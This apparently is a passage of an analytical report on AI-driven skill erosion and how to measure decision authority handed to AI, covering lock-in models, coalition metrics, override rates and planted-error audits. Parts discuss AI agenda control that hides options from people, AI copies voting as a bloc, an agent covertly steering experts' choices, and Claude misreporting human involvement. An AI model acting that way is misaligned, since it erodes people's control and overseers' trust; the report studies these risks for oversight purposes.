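One objection to models of this kind is that people can use the time AI saves them to practice other skills. Park and colleagues tested this with a two-skill version. Total skill rose slightly above its original level when AI could do only one of the skills and people moved all the saved time to the other, but people lost both skills when AI became good at both.

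### How well the evidence supports a threshold

Park and colleagues took their forgetting rates from studies of students, doctors performing endoscopies, GPS users and airline pilots. The rates range from 0.2 per cent a month for pilots to 4.7 per cent a session for students. Each comes from a single measured decline, which is enough to calculate a rate if the shape of the curve is already known. It cannot show the shape, because a steady fall, a fall that levels off and the start of a collapse could all produce the same measurement. The researchers acknowledge this, writing that current evidence supports the rates but not the threshold, which they call a hypothesis derived from the model.

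Their main test uses mathematics scores from PISA, the OECD's international assessment of 15-year-olds. They fitted the skill equation to 102 average scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using internet adoption as a proxy for delegation. With three parameters shared by all countries, the model explained 94.6 per cent of the variation in scores. Two simpler curves fitted slightly more closely but needed 16 and 30 parameters and did worse on a standard measure that penalises extra parameters.

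This is weaker support than it looks. The count of three parameters leaves out the starting skill that the model needs for each country, presumably its first score. Scores also differ much more between countries than they change within a country, so a model that kept every country at its first score would probably also explain most of the variation.

Internet adoption is also a poor proxy for delegation. A teenager with a smartphone may use it to avoid doing mathematics, to learn mathematics or to watch football. Since adoption rose steadily over the two decades, it would correlate with any other gradual change in schools or family life. The data end in 2022, before the release of GPT-4, so they contain almost no evidence about modern AI.

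The pandemic makes the fall even harder to interpret. The average score across OECD countries dropped from 500 in 2003 to 489 in 2018 and 472 in 2022. Park and colleagues correctly argue that the decline began before COVID-19, but 17 of the 28 points were lost between 2018 and 2022, when schools around the world closed.

To compare real systems with the threshold, the researchers divided AI scores by expert human scores on four tests of general knowledge, programming, medicine and law. The average ratio was 0.57 for GPT-3.5 and 0.86 for GPT-4, which would mean that AI passed the threshold in March 2023. That conclusion depends on a disputed bar exam score. If GPT-4 did less well than its developer reported, as a later analysis suggests, its average ratio is 0.83, just below the threshold.

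A ratio built from exam scores is unlikely to be the right measure of *K*. It leaves out price, convenience and how much of a job resembles an exam question. The researchers also cap each score at 1, and GPT-4.1 had already reached 0.96 by April 2025, so the ratio can barely distinguish later models. In the equations, the skilled state stops being stable once *K* reaches 1. Using the ratio as *K* would therefore soon make full dependence the only possible outcome in every field, which is hard to believe on the basis of four exams.

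### Why adopting AI can be easier than leaving it

*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) presents a model in which people watch one another to decide whether to work with or without AI. Someone who works without AI earns an amount equal to their skill, which ranges from 0 for a complete novice to 1 for an expert. In the basic version, every AI user earns the same benefit, *b*, however skilled they are. A benefit of 1 means that AI-assisted work is worth as much as an expert's unaided work.

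Skill moves towards 1 while people work without AI and towards 0 while they use it. At the default settings, if people reconsider their use of AI about once a week, their skills adapt over about five weeks. Each time they reconsider, they look at one other person at random. If that person works the other way, they switch with this probability:

**probability of switching = 0.5 + 0.4 × (the other person's earnings − own earnings)**

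If the benefit of AI is 0.6, an AI user who sees an expert earning 1 has a 66 per cent chance of switching to working without AI. But the switcher earns only what their own skill allows, which may be 0.1 after long use of AI. The next time they look at an AI user, they have a 70 per cent chance of switching back.

This makes adopting AI different from giving it up. In a population of experts, the first AI user earns *b* while everyone else earns 1, so AI spreads only if *b* is above 1. In a population that relies on AI, the first person to stop, whom Lambiotte calls a holdout, starts with almost no skill. Holdouts improve for as long as they persist, but many return to AI before they are good enough for anyone to copy.

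The population returns to unaided work only if each holdout persuades, on average, more than one other person before giving up. This happens when holdouts' average skill while holding out exceeds the benefit of AI. With a benefit of 0.6, Lambiotte's formula gives an average skill of about 0.26, so each holdout persuades about 0.6 others and the holdouts disappear. With a benefit of 0.2, their average skill is about 0.36 and each persuades about 1.3 others, so unaided work spreads. The break-even benefit is about 0.32. In simulations that placed 20 holdouts among 10,000 AI users, returns to unaided work stopped as the benefit rose from 0.30 to 0.34, matching the formula.

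When the benefit is between 0.32 and 1, the population stays in whichever state it is already in. If a fully reliant population has a benefit of 0.6, its members earn 40 per cent less than they would as experts, yet they keep using AI. Their dependence is also 0.6, because without AI they would at first produce nothing. None of them could give up AI without a loss, even though it compares poorly with the old method.

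People lose and regain skill at different speeds, but only the speed of relearning affects the return threshold. If relearning is twice as fast, the threshold rises from 0.32 to 0.49, so people can return while AI is still fairly useful. The speed of forgetting has no effect because a holdout in a fully reliant population starts with zero skill, however quickly it was lost.

How fast people forget skills determines how easily a mixed population tips into full reliance. With a benefit of 0.6 and the default settings, the tipping point is 59 per cent adoption, provided skills have had time to adjust to people's habits. It falls to 48 per cent if people forget twice as fast and rises to 71 per cent if they forget half as fast.

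Dependence therefore lasts for different reasons in the two models. In the model of Park and colleagues, relearning almost stops when skill reaches zero. Even if nobody delegates, people with no skill learn about 25 times more slowly than people who are halfway to full skill. In Lambiotte's model, beginners learn fastest, and an individual who persists will become an expert. The population stays reliant because most people give up too soon and the few who improve don't attract enough followers.

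Park and colleagues probably exaggerate how permanent the loss of skill would be. They write that it would take about 2,000 time units to get from zero skill to 0.5 after AI is removed, and that a society that delegates for a decade might need centuries to recover. Elsewhere, they give a recovery time of 77.8 units for the same ε. Solving their skill equation with the baseline values gives about 92 units, the first 50 of which are needed to reach a skill of 0.1. Someone who delegates everything loses half their skill in 23 units, so relearning takes about four times as long as forgetting in this model.

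The right remedy depends on which explanation is closer to the truth. If relearning stalls near zero, a country would want to keep some teachers and practitioners in every important skill, so that nobody has to start from nothing. If the difficulty is that people give up too early, the country could pay people to keep relearning while their unaided work is still poor. Lock-in may also have causes other than skill. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) traces it to a prisoner's dilemma, in which delegation suits each person but lowers the standards that everyone shares.

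### When AI users crowd one another

A loop between delegation and skill does not always create two stable states. In Frigerio and colleagues' model, AI-assisted work also becomes less original, and so less valuable, as more people use similar tools. An advertising agency, for example, gains little from an AI slogan if its competitors have similar ones. The model has two stable states only if skill loss makes AI more attractive faster than this loss of originality makes it less attractive. Otherwise the population settles at a stable mixture of users and non-users.

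Lambiotte reaches a similar conclusion. At the default settings, lock-in becomes impossible only if universal adoption reduces the value of AI-assisted work by more than about 0.68, on a scale where expert work is worth 1. A reduction that large might happen in creative work but seems unlikely for processing tax returns, where nobody pays extra for originality. Frigerio and colleagues also find that more varied AI output can make widespread adoption harder to reverse, because it removes one reason to stop using AI.

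Lock-in is also weaker when skilled people get more out of AI than novices do. When Lambiotte tested this with some crowding, the range of benefits that allows lock-in narrowed from 0.24 to 0.05 as the contribution of skill rose from 0 to 0.4. For any particular job, it would therefore help to know whether experts still get better results from AI than beginners do.

### Why adoption and average skill are not enough

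The most useful result for measurement comes from Lambiotte, who simulated populations with the same adoption and average skill. Some returned to unaided work while others became fully reliant on AI, depending on who held the remaining skill.

The two hypothetical populations below each have 1,000 people, of whom 700 use AI, with a benefit of 0.6. For simplicity, everyone is either an expert with a skill of 1 or a novice with a skill of 0. Both populations have about 600 experts, so their average skill is about 0.6.

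| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Non-users who are experts | 95% (285 people) | 30% (90 people) |
| AI users who are experts | 45% (315 people) | 73% (511 people) |
| Share of expert non-users needed to return | 77% | 55% |
| Outcome | Returns to unaided work | Everyone ends up using AI |

The third row comes from a line that Lambiotte fitted to the simulations. If p<sub>H</sub> is the share of non-users who are experts and p<sub>A</sub> is the share of AI users who are, the boundary between the two outcomes is:

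**p<sub>H</sub> = 1.13 − 0.80 × p<sub>A</sub>**

For population A, the boundary is 1.13 − 0.80 × 0.45 = 0.77. The actual share of expert non-users is 0.95, above the boundary, so the population returns. For population B, the boundary is 1.13 − 0.80 × 0.73 = 0.55, and the actual share is 0.30, well below it.

The populations differ because people can only copy what they see. In population A, non-users earn 0.95 on average and AI users earn 0.6, so unaided work looks attractive. In population B, non-users earn only 0.3. Population B has plenty of experts, but most of them use AI, so others cannot see their ability, which fades in the meantime.

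Expert AI users still affect the outcome, because they bring their remaining skill with them if they switch back. If half of non-users and 90 per cent of AI users are experts, non-users earn 0.5, less than AI users, so adoption rises at first. But the boundary is 0.41, and the population eventually returns to non-use. In these simulations, an expert non-user influences the outcome about three times as much as an expert AI user.

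To test how much this matters for prediction, Lambiotte ran 8,820 simulations with 70 per cent initial adoption and various distributions of skill. Always predicting the more common outcome would be right in 71.4 per cent of them. Predictions from average skill were right in 85.6 per cent, and predictions from a fuller description that tracks adoption and the average and spread of skill in each group were right in 96.7 per cent. Most of the improvement came from the spread, since predictions from the two group averages without it were right in only 87.8 per cent.

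The spread of skill among non-users matters because novices are the first to switch to AI. If half of non-users are experts and half are novices, the novices soon switch and the remaining non-users look highly skilled. If all non-users are mediocre, no group of experts remains.

The fuller description improves prediction most when a society could still reach either outcome. When initial adoption was 80 per cent, average skill predicted 96.6 per cent of outcomes and the fuller description 98.3 per cent. About 94 per cent of those populations had the same outcome, so there was little left to predict.

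Frigerio and colleagues show that averages can also hide inequality. Suppose half the population uses AI and average skill is 0.5. If people often switch between working with and without AI, their approximation gives non-users an average skill of about 0.55 and AI users about 0.45. If people rarely switch, the averages could be 0.88 and 0.13. The population that rarely switches is less likely to become locked in, because it still has a group of experts, but it is much more unequal, and its AI users would be nearly helpless in an outage.

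### How a temporary advantage can have lasting effects

Companies sometimes sell new products below cost to attract customers. To model a similar incentive to use AI, Lambiotte started a simulation with few AI users and a benefit of 0.6, raised the benefit to 1.2 for a limited time, and then returned it to 0.6.

In this test, 2 per cent of decisions were random, representing curiosity, newcomers or a tool that is temporarily unavailable. When the advantage lasted 15 time units, all 20 simulated populations returned to low adoption. At 16 units, 30 per cent stayed reliant, and at 17 or more, all did. If people reconsider their use of AI once a week, this critical period is about four months.

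The critical period depends on how fast people forget. It was about 37 weeks when skills faded at a quarter of the default speed and 11 weeks at four times the default. It also depends on how many people already use AI, because adoption takes time to spread from a small group. The critical period rose from 16 to about 24 weeks when fewer decisions were random, which meant fewer early users.

The numbers of weeks mean little, since nobody has fitted the model to real people. But the test suggests that it is a warning sign when a profession adopts AI while prices are low. A regulator should then check how well its members work without AI before prices rise, because adoption may not fall afterwards.

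Adoption figures could also mislead in the other direction. In Lambiotte's model, as the benefit of AI gradually rose, adoption stayed low until the benefit reached about 0.86, then increased abruptly. When the benefit fell again, adoption stayed high until the benefit dropped to about 0.45. Between these two values, the same tool at the same price could have few or many users, depending on whether adoption was already high.

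Skill loss and lock-in matter most if AI gets worse, more expensive or unavailable. If its benefit rises above 1 and stays there, people have no economic reason to return to working without it, and their continued use is not lock-in. They could still lose influence, as in the gradual disempowerment argument, but a model in which people care only about earnings cannot capture that loss.

### Projected timelines for institutions

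*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) models a similar process in government. In the model, officials' capacity to question AI recommendations shrinks by up to 8 per cent a year through delegation and another 9 per cent through disuse. Sahoo projects that this capacity will pass a point of no return within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with standard safeguards such as registers for contesting AI decisions.

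At least one of the cited studies does not support these rates. Sahoo cites *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory* (Lewandowsky, Oberauer and Brown, 2009) as evidence that complex cognitive skills degrade by 10 to 20 per cent a month without practice. That paper is about short-term memory, and it argues against the idea that people forget mainly because time passes. Sahoo's source for the capability that organisations lose when staff change roles also looks doubtful, because its title concerns superintelligence and corporate capitalism.

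The conclusion that decline is irreversible also follows directly from the equation, which multiplies each year's capacity by a number no greater than 1, so capacity can stay level or fall but never recover. Sahoo reports that changing the rates moves the point of no return to between 8 and 50 years but does not remove it, which is unsurprising in a model with no way to rebuild capacity. The projections are best read as describing what would happen if governments lost expertise every year and never trained anyone.

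### How societies might respond

People in these models can switch to AI or away from it, but they cannot strike, pass a law or change their minds about what AI is for. Jedlička's objection to gradual disempowerment scenarios therefore also applies to the skill models. He adds that people respond to what they believe a technology will do, as well as to its measurable effects. For example, workers might organise against AI because they blame it for job losses that had other causes.

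Jedlička's historical examples include the Luddites, who destroyed textile machinery in England in 1811 and 1812, and the rioters who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded limits on the use of AI. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. He also expects some groups to defend AI because their jobs and profits will depend on it, so a political response could strengthen dependence as well as weaken it.

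The skill models allow a rough test of how much resistance might matter. In Lambiotte's model, lock-in is possible at any benefit between 0.32 and 1 if people only copy one another. If 2 per cent of decisions are random, the range shrinks to between 0.48 and 0.82. A few people who work without AI for reasons of their own can make a return much easier, because others can still see an alternative. A union rule or a legal requirement that people do some of the work might have a similar effect, although a model of random choices can't show how large it would be.

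Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, since the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI differently. In the models, everyone belongs to a single population and can observe anyone else. But one country might lose a skill that another keeps. The second could then supply teachers and working examples if it were willing to share them.

### What these models suggest measuring

The models suggest that a statistics office should measure unaided skill separately for people who do and do not use AI, and publish the spread as well as the average. The same applies to organisations. A benefits office that wanted to return to manual work would look at offices that still process claims by hand, so it matters whether any exist and how well they perform.

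An ordinary survey would struggle to describe how skills vary among people who don't use AI. If 95 per cent of a profession uses it, a random sample of 1,000 people would include only about 50 non-users. The office would need to find and test extra non-users. It should also test people who have recently adopted AI, since they may retain much of their skill for a while and could still bring it back.

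Relearning should be measured separately from forgetting because it may happen at a different speed. Comparing people before and after they adopt AI shows how much skill they have lost, but not how long they would take to recover it. To find out, researchers could ask long-term users to work without AI for several weeks and test them repeatedly. They could also record how many give up and why, because the return threshold in Lambiotte's model depends on how long holdouts persist.

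Repeated tests could also help distinguish between the models. Park and colleagues predict that people who have lost nearly all their skill will improve very slowly at first and then speed up, while Lambiotte predicts that they will improve fastest at the beginning. Three or four tests during the first months without AI might be enough to tell which pattern better fits a particular skill.

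## Measuring decision authority handed to AI systems

Measuring the stock of decision authority handed to AI systems requires evidence about both who has the formal power to decide and how people behave when they could overrule the AI. Organisations usually write down who may decide what, but practice can differ from the written rules. If a caseworker has the right to reject any recommendation from an AI system but never does, the AI is in effect making the decisions.

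### Counting the groups that can decide

In the RAND report *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) measure formal power with tools from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups make decisions. Their basic unit is the decisive coalition, a group whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would make it no longer decisive. Moon and Boudreaux add AI systems to these groups and propose three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and their composition, including how many members are human.

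One account describes three ways AI can reduce human agency. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in decisions. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain decision-making power of their own. In agenda control, AI shapes the options people choose from.

A hypothetical committee of five that decides by majority vote shows how the metrics work. Any three members can settle a matter, and no two can, so every group of three is a minimal coalition. There are ten such groups. If *h* members are human, the number of groups without an AI member is:

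**all-human minimal coalitions = h × (h − 1) × (h − 2) ÷ 6**

Suppose AI systems replace the members one at a time:

| AI members | Minimal coalitions | Only humans | Only AI | Minimal coalitions if the AI members always vote together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1 |

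If the members vote independently, there are always ten minimal coalitions, each with three members, and every seat belongs to six of them. Replacing humans with AI members changes only who is in each coalition. After two replacements, the three remaining humans can still carry a vote if they all agree. After the third, the two remaining humans need an AI member's support to pass anything, while the three AI members can settle any matter by themselves.

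The size and number of minimal coalitions become useful when people leave without a replacement or AI systems join as extra members. If the committee shrinks from five humans to three, two votes are enough. The number of minimal coalitions falls from ten to three and their size from three members to two, but all of them are still entirely human. If the committee keeps its five humans and adds two AI members, it needs four votes out of seven, and only five of the 35 minimal coalitions are entirely human.

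The number of all-human coalitions falls fastest at the beginning, when people have lost the least control. In a committee of nine, replacing two people cuts it from 126 to 21, a drop of 83 per cent, although humans still hold seven of the nine votes. The count is therefore a sensitive early signal but a poor measure of how much control people have lost. Moon and Boudreaux hope that their metrics will help to detect nonlinear acceleration, but this count falls nonlinearly even when people are replaced at a steady rate.

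The last column of the table shows what happens if the AI members are copies of one model and always agree. Two copies act like one member with two votes. They can win with any one of the three humans, or the three humans can win together, so there are four minimal coalitions. Three copies win every vote without any humans. Counting seats alone would miss this, so a measure of coalition composition should also record which AI members share a model.

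Moon and Boudreaux suggest that policymakers consider requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions in high-stakes fields, such as military applications and critical infrastructure. The number of AI members allowed would depend on how the rule is worded. If every decisive coalition must include at least one human, the committee of five can have two AI members. If humans must make up most of every minimal coalition, it can have only one. A third version would let AI fill more seats but void any decision that no human supports. With three AI members, the two humans could then block a decision together but would need an AI member's vote to pass one.

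### When AI chooses the options

Agenda control leaves all of these numbers unchanged. Suppose the five members are all human and have money for one project. Their preferences are:

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two members | Clinic | Library | Bus line |
| Two members | Library | Bus line | Clinic |
| One member | Bus line | Clinic | Library |

The clinic beats the library by three votes to two, the library beats the bus line by four to one, and the bus line beats the clinic by three to two. An AI system that prepares a shortlist of two can therefore produce any of the three results. If it offers the clinic and the library, the clinic wins, and if it offers the clinic and the bus line, the bus line wins. The members vote freely each time, and all ten minimal coalitions still consist entirely of humans.

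Cycles like this one are a well-known problem in social choice theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* explains the field's best-known result, which proves that no procedure for ranking options collectively can satisfy certain conditions about people's autonomy and the rationality of their preferences. Whoever sets the agenda has less influence when one option would beat every other, but can still keep that option off the list.

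Moon and Boudreaux treat agenda control as a separate pathway and recommend testing when AI systems shape which options reach human decision-makers. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the subtlest of the three pathways and "practically invisible", because people never learn about the options the AI left out.

Coalition counts could capture agenda control if analysts applied them to every possible option, not just those on the shortlist. To adopt a project, the committee would then need three human votes and the AI's decision to list it. Each of the ten minimal coalitions would have four members, including the AI. If members could add projects to the list themselves, all ten coalitions would be entirely human again. Counting over every option is consistent with the model's end state, which Moon and Boudreaux define over "all choices". Analysts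 would need to know what the AI had left out, so an organisation could keep the full list of candidates, ask people to draw up their own shortlists for a random sample of decisions, and compare them with the AI's.

### The formal end state

Moon and Boudreaux identify the end point of lost agency as a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices. They offer it as a reference point people can use to monitor how far they are from a situation they could not reverse.

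The number of minimal coalitions alone is an unreliable measure of the distance to the end state. A committee of five independent AI members deciding by majority has ten minimal coalitions, so it has not reached the end state, even though no human decides anything. Five humans who decide only by unanimity have a single minimal coalition, all five of them, yet they have lost nothing to AI. A human dictator is also a single minimal coalition. The end state is alarming only if the coalition excludes most people, so the count has to be reported with the coalition's size and composition.

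A theorem by Gafni (2025) gives some support to the idea that extreme concentration of power is hard to undo. Gafni studied groups that use a voting rule to decide whether to replace that same rule, and calls a rule self-maintaining if no other rule can replace it. In one setting, where voters' preferences are independent and unbiased, only a dictatorship is self-maintaining. Groups that share power can vote to change how they share it, while a dictator has to agree to give it up. But the theorem depends on assumptions about what voters believe and doesn't cover the practical obstacles to reversing a decision.

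Boudreaux gives three reasons why the end state might be permanent: AI systems would have to agree to return power, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from many institutions would be costly and complicated. Coalition counts can represent only the first reason. For example, a committee could formally have ten all-human coalitions even if no person on it still understood the business it votes on.

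### Proxies for authority in practice

Most decisions don't go to a committee. Typically, an AI system makes a recommendation and one official signs it. The official alone is the decisive coalition, so a formal count would show complete human control even if the official accepted every recommendation without reading it.

Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time and space they have to decide, and whether an AI system has authority over one task or many. All three are proxies, and he puts more weight on their trends than their levels. RAND is developing "agency audits" that would assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making.

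Time for review is perhaps the easiest of these to check, because an auditor can use staffing figures to work out how many decisions an official could properly review, without observing anyone. An official who must sign 200 recommendations in a working day of seven and a half hours has two and a quarter minutes for each. If reading a file properly takes ten minutes, the official can read at most 45 of them, or 22.5 per cent. In practice, the AI makes the other 155 decisions, regardless of the formal rules.

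Scope is harder to summarise in one number, since a count of systems would treat one that sorts letters the same as one that sets tax policy. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* offers a useful scale, based on how the company's employees gain responsibility. Junior staff carry out a task that someone else has specified, such as fixing a broken button. More experienced staff receive a goal and work out the approach, and the most senior decide which problems are worth working on. The same article reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026. Claude could write all of the code without choosing any of the projects, so this figure does not measure the scope of its authority.

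### What public registers record

Several governments publish lists of the algorithms they use, and these lists could provide a direct count of delegated decisions. Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central government departments to describe tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public. The Netherlands opened a national algorithm register in December 2022. Canada requires federal departments to publish an impact assessment for their automated decision systems.

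These records contain some of the information needed for a stock measure. Dutch entries show whether an algorithm is in development, in use or out of use, so a researcher could work out additions and removals. British records describe how often officials use a tool and how humans review it. In the Canadian questionnaire, departments report whether people can override the system and whether the department will log the overrides.

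None of the three routinely publishes the number of overrides or shows whether officials could still do the work if the system disappeared. Registers also count tools, which vary enormously in importance. A tax authority might use one tool to choose 2,000 audits in its first year and 200,000 in its third, while its register shows a single entry throughout. An official who pastes a difficult case into a general-purpose chatbot may hand over a decision without creating any entry.

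These registers mostly don't cover companies' internal decisions, although one proposed indicator is the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes. A more useful public register would list, for each type of decision, how many cases the system handled, how often staff overrode its recommendation and how long they had to review it. Departments that already log overrides could publish those totals with little extra work.

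### How much freedom people give coding agents

The most detailed public data on delegation come from AI companies. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined millions of interactions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and with agents that customers had built on its models. Claude Code asks the user to approve each action by default, but users can turn on automatic approval.

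Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, this rose to more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people who had used it around ten times. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise as they gain experience, from checking each step beforehand to letting Claude proceed and stepping in if something goes wrong.

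That is plausible, but the figures don't show that supervision stayed equally effective. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the same data less favourably, with a heading that says experienced users grant more freedom "but don't intervene much more often". Many interruptions also aren't meant to correct the AI. About 32 per cent supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17 per cent happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 per cent because the user already had enough help. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they supply context or corrections in about 3 per cent of turns.

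The comparison between new and experienced users may also exaggerate how much individuals change. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study appeared had averaged about five a day, including weekends. Such heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the start. Following the same people over time would show how much their habits changed.

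Claude also gave some control back by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. But the most common reason for stopping, at 35 per cent of stops, was to let the user choose between approaches Claude had proposed. The user makes the final choice in these cases, but only after the AI has framed the options, so counting every such question as human control would overstate how much control users have.

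Anthropic examined 998,481 actions by customers' agents, such as running a piece of code or sending a message. Claude classified 73 per cent of them as having some human involvement, ranging from 87 per cent for the simplest tasks to 67 per cent for the most complex. These figures are upper limits because manual checks found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. However, customers may also review an agent's work later, outside the data that Anthropic can see. Only 0.8 per cent of the actions, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible.

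The study also found that the longest 0.1% of turns lasted at least about 25 minutes in early October 2025 and more than 45 minutes by January 2026, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. Turn length is a weak proxy for authority, because a faster model can do the same work in less time. But these figures show that a typical user's habits can stay the same while a few people hand over much more.

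Comparable figures from outside AI companies are scarce. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* combines activity records from Claude Code with productivity data from GitHub, where programmers store and review code. Like Anthropic, it looks at the longest turns and at how much people intervene. An employer could apply this method to its own records without waiting for an AI company to publish data. The method would still cover only programming, which accounted for almost half of the agent actions in Anthropic's sample. Software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it by running it, so programmers' supervision habits may not carry over to law or medicine.

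### The share of AI research that Claude leads

Anthropic has also tried to measure how much authority AI has across the company's AI research. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, covers how much of that research AI performs, how well people oversee agents, and how the company allocates computing power. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, describes the concern as a shift from AI that "collaborates" with people to AI that "leads" by making consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take.

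Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. AI collaborated on more than 90 per cent of it, according to Dunya News' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. Even so, the increase is too large to be a small classification error.

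It is less clear how much existing authority moved from people to Claude. If researchers lead 100 projects and Claude starts leading 35 that nobody would otherwise have attempted, Claude's share is 26 per cent (35 out of 135), even though researchers still lead all their original projects. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog made the general point that the "fraction of work done by AIs" doesn't account for how AI changes the work a company does. Anthropic's employees said in an earlier survey that 27 per cent of their work with Claude would not otherwise have been done. Most respondents also said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work.

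The share also leaves out how much each decision matters. According to Globaia's summary of *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the outside AI evaluator METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI, mainly through AI helping researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life".

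METR's findings are compatible with Anthropic's 26 per cent if Claude leads many projects but few of the most important ones. A stock measure should therefore report authority separately for routine and important decisions. Human influence over Anthropic's direction might hardly change if Claude's share doubled because it ran more small experiments, but a rise of one percentage point could matter more if Claude began choosing which models to train.

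Outsiders can check little of this. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to its internal risk teams' and to have them monitor metrics such as these. Until these evaluators can publish how they classified the work, Anthropic's research share is most useful for showing the direction of change within one company.

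### What a low override rate means

People who rarely overrule an AI system may be following good advice or approving it without thinking. *The human in the loop illusion*, in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, cites a 93 per cent approval rate for coding agents' permission requests. A rate that high could mean that the agents are excellent or that programmers have stopped reading the requests.

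Some evidence supports the reassuring explanation, that competent reviewers are rejecting less advice because the advice has improved. Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's employees reduced their interventions from 5.4 to 3.3 per Claude Code session, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks, as judged by Claude itself, doubled. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes another internal test, of whether Claude could choose a better next step than a researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51 per cent in November 2025 to 64 per cent in April 2026.

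The ambiguity is easy to see in two hypothetical offices that each review 1,000 AI recommendations:

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong recommendations that staff reject | 18 | 20 |
| Correct recommendations that staff reject | 2 | 0 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Errors that get through | 2 | 80 |

In hypothetical office A, the AI makes few errors and the staff catch nine in ten of them. In office B, the AI is wrong five times as often and the staff catch one error in five. The two offices have nearly the same override rate, so a regulator who saw only that rate would treat them as equal, although office B lets through 40 times as many errors.

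An auditor can tell offices A and B apart by planting errors. The auditor adds recommendations known to be wrong to the normal workload, records how many the staff reject, and withdraws the rest before they affect anyone. Airports similarly test security screeners by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage. With 20 planted errors, office A would catch about 18 and office B about 4. Allowing for chance, those results imply catch rates of roughly 70 to 97 per cent for office A and 8 to 42 per cent for office B, so even this small test would distinguish them.

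The catch rate also gives an estimate of how often the AI is wrong:

**estimated real errors = real errors caught ÷ share of planted errors caught**

For office A, 18 ÷ 0.9 gives 20 errors, and for office B, 20 ÷ 0.2 gives 100. These estimates hold only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. A planted claim from someone aged 212 would be much easier to spot than a real error such as a misread clause in a tenancy agreement. To make planted errors more realistic, an auditor could copy mistakes that the system has actually made into new cases.

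The test can also change the behaviour it measures. Staff who expect planted errors may read more carefully than usual, so the test would overstate how many errors they normally catch. They may also start to reject anything unusual, so the auditor should include strange but correct recommendations and count how many the staff reject. The workload should be the same as in normal work, because someone who catches 90 per cent of errors with ten minutes per case may catch far fewer with two.

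### Testing deference when there is no right answer

Planted errors don't work for judgement calls, where two experts can reasonably choose differently. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin planted preferences instead. They asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect, to analyse a dataset with an AI coding agent and recommend whether to roll out or discontinue a policy. For four analytical decisions and the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The agent made an honest case for that option, and the participants did not know it had an assigned preference.

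Participants chose the agent's option in 86 per cent of the analytical decisions. A coin toss decided which option the agent favoured, so the figure would be about 50 per cent if the agent had no influence, even if one option was better than the other. The agent's assigned preference on the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance. But the earlier choices still shaped the outcome. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's preferences on the four analytical decisions alone predicted 82 per cent of the final recommendations, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common recommendation.

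More than half of the participants felt that the recommendation was more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. Most of the agent's influence would therefore have been missed by an audit that asked experts whether they or the agent had made the decision, and by a coalition count, which would have attributed every decision to one human.

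The participants may have deferred partly because little was at stake for them, and a team that debated its methods might defer less. A sample of fifty people working on one kind of problem is also too narrow to establish a general rate of deference. But other organisations could copy the design. A ministry that uses AI to prepare policy options could randomly vary which of two acceptable options the AI favours, then compare the officials' choices. It should use practice cases, or decisions where either option would serve the public equally well.

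### Whether a faithful delegate takes authority away

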